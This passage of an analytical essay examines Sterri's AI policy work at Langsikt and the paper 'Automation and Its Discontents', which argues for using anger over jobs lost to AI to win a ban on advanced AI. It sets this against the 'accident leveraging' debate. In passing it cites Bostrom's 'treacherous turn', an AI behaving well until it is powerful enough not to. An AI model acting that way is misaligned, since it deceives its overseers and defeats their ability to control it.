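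The essay is about work and power. Sterri warns that the future will be dystopian if nobody solves the paradox, but doesn't discuss human extinction. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a later paper with Peder Skjelbred, argues that job losses could mobilise labour movements to demand a ban on dangerous AI research.

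## AI policy at Langsikt and the case for a ban on advanced AI

Sterri had been working on AI policy for more than two years when that paper came out. Langsikt, where they are fagsjef, is a limited company that may not pay dividends. Its stated purpose is to develop and promote policies for a better and safer future for present and future generations, and it is independent of political parties. According to the company listing *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, it was formed on 30 May 2023, and Eirik Mofoss is both chief executive and chair. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended a grant of $484,000 over two years for work on Norwegian aid policy rather than AI.

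Sterri already used the title fagsjef in the slides for the SINTEF talk in September 2023. A second company listing, Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, still gave him that title in 2026 and listed nine employees. Tellef Solbakk Raabe has also worked on AI and other emerging technologies there as a senior adviser, according to *CV, Dr Tellef Solbakk Raabe* (Raabe, 2025).

The SINTEF talk was mostly about emissions. Sterri considered climate neutrality, a ranking of projects by benefit to society, a carbon tax, and a rule that machine learning must advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. That rule would treat a project that advances one goal slightly the same as one that advances many goals a lot. Sterri ended by saying that there are reasons other than emissions to control the most powerful models, and that the ranking might be useful for this because it would let officials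 stop projects that could do serious harm. A carbon tax would make a dangerous model more expensive to train, but it wouldn't stop a company that expects a large enough profit.

### What Langsikt asked the government for

In November 2023, Langsikt sent the government advice on a new national digital strategy. The submission, *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (Senter for langsiktig politikk, 2023), has no named authors, so Sterri's role in it is unclear, but it cites their essay on the transition paradox as a source on economic disruption.

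Langsikt's main worry was that developers were building ever more powerful models without understanding them much better. It distinguished three kinds of risk: misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; accidents with systems that don't behave as intended; and structural problems, such as discrimination, economic upheaval and races between states or companies. It expected all three to grow as AI became more powerful.

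Its proposals were fairly conventional. Norway should keep a register of risky AI systems and of accidents that AI may have caused, and public investigators should examine the serious accidents, as they do in transport. A government commission should study what AI means for national security. Part of the billion kroner set aside for AI research should go to making models safe and understandable, and the law should specify when developers are liable for accidents and misuse. Langsikt also wanted Norway to appoint an AI ambassador and join talks on international bodies that could enforce agreements or regulate access to computing power.

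Langsikt held that most uses of AI are low-risk, and asked for easier access to health data and a possible market for data, an idea close to the one Sterri was teaching in Oslo. This programme doesn't amount to a ban, and it is sensible for a small country that doesn't build the most powerful models. But two years later, Sterri was asking whether such safety work could make things worse.

### Waiting for an accident

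Sterri wrote "Automation and Its Discontents" with Peder Skjelbred. The byline gives the University of Oslo as the affiliation, so it would be wrong to read the paper as Langsikt's policy. Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, dates it to December 2025 and lists it as one of four responses to an article the journal published in June.

In that article, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban the research. If someone does build it, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or we may be able to detect and disable any system that would. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the ban a cultural plateau. It could allow today's systems and forbid anything stronger,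 or even outlaw machine learning. Governments might enforce it by controlling the specialized chips that large models need.

Such a ban is hard to get. Governments and companies don't agree that AI is that dangerous, they want its benefits, and each has a reason to carry on if the others stop. An accident could persuade them of the danger and give them something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it. But the accident would have to be large enough to alarm people, and large accidents are less likely than small ones. It would also have to be clearly caused by the AI system and hard to fix by adjusting that system.

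If a ban depends on accidents, preventing them makes it less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think people who want a ban should put more effort into accident leveraging, which means using an AI accident, once it has happened, to win support for one. They don't conclude that we should let cities be destroyed, and they accept that preventing a given accident may still be right.

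Sterri and Skjelbred agree that people are unlikely to support a ban before they have seen AI do harm. They add that ordinary safety work may speed up AI development, because the training methods that make models better behaved have also made them easier to sell. But they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed.

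They also doubt that it would work. If an AI system kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call this a technical glitch and promise to fix it. If it nearly kills everyone, it may be too late to regain control. There may also be no warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that there may be no fire alarm for dangerous AI, and Nick Bostrom has described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. Public investigations like those Langsikt proposed would make it harder to explain an accident away, but they can't help if humanity can't recover from the first serious accident.

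### Using anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred instead propose automation leveraging, which means using anger over jobs lost to AI to win support for a ban. They think widespread automation is likely and arguably already under way, and that mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch.

The strategy depends on how quickly machines replace workers. When the change is fast, people need time to find new jobs, and many have to retrain because employers no longer want their old skills. Some may not try because they expect AI to take their next job too. An accountant who loses her job, for example, may see no point in training as a data analyst if AI will do that work by the time she qualifies. Sterri and Skjelbred call this anticipatory helplessness, and expect it to make unemployment worse.

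If the same losses come slowly, new kinds of work have time to appear and governments can calm people with small concessions. The accountant may also conclude that she failed to keep her skills up to date. If half her profession loses its work in two years, she is more likely to see it as something AI companies did to all of them. Sterri and Skjelbred think workers need this sense of a shared crisis to unite across borders.

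They therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who want a ban may have reason to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it. Their examples are labour protections, taxes on AI use, and transfers such as a basic income. They argue that once enough people have lost their jobs, or reasonably expect to, the movement has to turn their anger into a demand for restrictions.

Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to join, along with employers' organisations and small businesses that stand to lose a lot from rapid change. Many of them have little interest in the risk of extinction, but they would demand a freeze on AI to protect their livelihoods, which would also protect everyone from existential risk. Sterri and Skjelbred's use of "ban" includes a temporary moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe, and they would prefer reliably safe AI to a blanket ban.

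It is less clear why workers would demand this kind of ban. Workers who fear for their jobs have most reason to want companies to stop using AI, but Sterri and Skjelbred need a ban on developing it. They argue that a ban on use alone would be dangerous, because investors could keep funding research while they worked to overturn it, and if they succeeded, much more powerful systems would arrive all at once. The movement's organisers would therefore have to persuade angry workers to demand a ban on development rather than the more obvious ban on use.

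### The dangers they admit

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that rapid automation could itself increase existential risk. Unemployment among highly educated people may make more of them willing to use AI for mass violence. It may also produce an authoritarian or fascist backlash, which would make international cooperation on a ban less likely. Rising tension between states could increase the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

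They argue against slowing automation and campaigning directly for a ban, because it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers face a clear threat, and because a ban on use would fail in the way described above.

They also concede that automation leveraging is ethically dubious, but consider it better than accident leveraging, which they see as closer to terrorism. We normally let a firm replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

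This defence is weak because the firm accepts harm to workers as a side effect of getting the machine's output, while the strategy depends on that harm to produce the anger. The strategy is then meant to freeze the technology, which would deprive workers of some of the long-run benefits that were supposed to justify their losses. In Sterri's earlier work, people who bear a burden for others, such as kidney donors and those who take a riskier vaccine, get something in return. Here the workers bear the burden, and compensating them would make the strategy less effective.

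The plan would also be hard to carry out. Workers won't trust leaders who did nothing to protect their jobs, so some AI safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others organised the resistance. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the two groups could coordinate secretly. The plan would fail if they were found out, and describing it in an open-access journal probably made secrecy harder.

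### Would the backlash come too late?

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that rapid automation may well come before AI that threatens humanity. They reason that powerful models cost enormous sums and that investors will stop paying unless they see a business case, so companies have to release products along the way. They are answering the objection that AI will become dangerous long before it has put enough people out of work, because more things slow down automation in ordinary businesses than slow down the development of a dangerous model.

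The answer shows that companies need customers, or at least investors who expect them, but not that their products have to replace many workers. A company can earn money from tools that help people do their jobs, and investors can fund it for years in the hope of later profits. Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that businesses had been slow to adopt AI, although the best models could already do much of the work of office staff. They conclude that there is room to speed up automation before society falls into chaos. But the slow adoption also supports the objection, because it suggests that AI's abilities can grow much faster than its effect on jobs.

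If the ban did come in time, workers might also want to stop AI safety research, fearing that it would lead to the systems that replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would learn to tell safety research apart from the research that the ban targets, so that safety work could continue until it was safe to lift the ban.

### The reply from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to their critics on 25 December 2025. They attribute to Sterri and Skjelbred a sentence that isn't in the published paper, so they may have been answering an earlier draft. Most of their points also apply to the published version.

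They deny that accident leveraging means causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. It means working hard to get a ban after an accident has happened. They grant that putting resources into this may make accidents more likely, but argue that nobody does everything possible to prevent accidents, and we don't usually say that everyone allows them. This answers the comparison with terrorism, but the moral objection remains, because their June article also suggests that supporters may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing models before release, partly because licensing prevents more accidents. Choosing a policy for that reason would come close to allowing accidents.

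Cappelen and colleagues next argue that labour unrest has rarely produced lasting bans, and they know of no good example of it leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought the new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the same rebellion, but only as evidence that losing work to machines makes people angry. The best counterexample Cappelen and colleagues can find is New Jersey, where a law inspired by worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. The example does little to help Sterri and Skjelbred, since New Jersey doesn't fall behind its neighbours in any way that matters by employing people to fill cars.

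A country that bans AI alone might fall behind. If unrest led Europe to stop developing AI, the United States and China could carry on and expect faster growth. That would give every government a reason to leave a global agreement. Cappelen and colleagues add that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. I find no mechanism in Sterri and Skjelbred's paper that solves this. They expect labour movements to coordinate across borders, and workers in countries with less automation to see what is coming, but China doesn't allow independent trade unions. This objection is probably the most damaging, because a ban that leaves out one of the leading AI powers wouldn't protect anybody from extinction.

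Finally, the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to remove, so fast automation might make a ban less likely even as it makes people angrier. Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that they only want to freeze AI at a certain level, which would let businesses keep the systems they have. But companies and governments that depend on AI will also want better systems. Cappelen and colleagues don't know how to weigh this against the stronger public support, and would like someone to test or model the whole hypothesis.

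### Does the paper fit the 2022 essay?

In the 2022 essay, workers who lose their jobs to AI also lose the power to strike, so they struggle to win the institutions they need. But in the paper, workers force governments worldwide to ban the research. Sterri and Skjelbred don't cite the essay or discuss the apparent contradiction.

The argument for a ban is more consistent if workers act before AI has replaced them. Sterri and Skjelbred say several times that the expectation of automation may be enough to make workers act. Dockworkers who have seen AI take over the cranes at another port can still stop work at their own, and the employers and small businesses in the coalition have influence that doesn't depend on strikes. A ban also has an advantage over a basic income, which politicians can cut once workers have lost their bargaining power. If the ban comes early enough, workers keep that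 power and can use it to defend the ban.

But fast automation makes this harder, because it leaves workers less time between becoming alarmed and becoming powerless. Sterri and Skjelbred want automation to be fast so that workers see a common threat. According to the essay, people without work may also blame immigrants or foreign powers instead of uniting. In the paper, this danger is the authoritarian backlash, a risk that the strategy has to accept.

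The two texts conflict more directly over what to do now. In 2022, Sterri wrote that solving the transition paradox couldn't be an afterthought, which is a reason to build protections while workers can still demand them. The paper suggests that people who want a ban may have to oppose such protections for a time. If they did and the ban never came, workers would have neither, and by Sterri's argument they would then be in a poor position to demand either.
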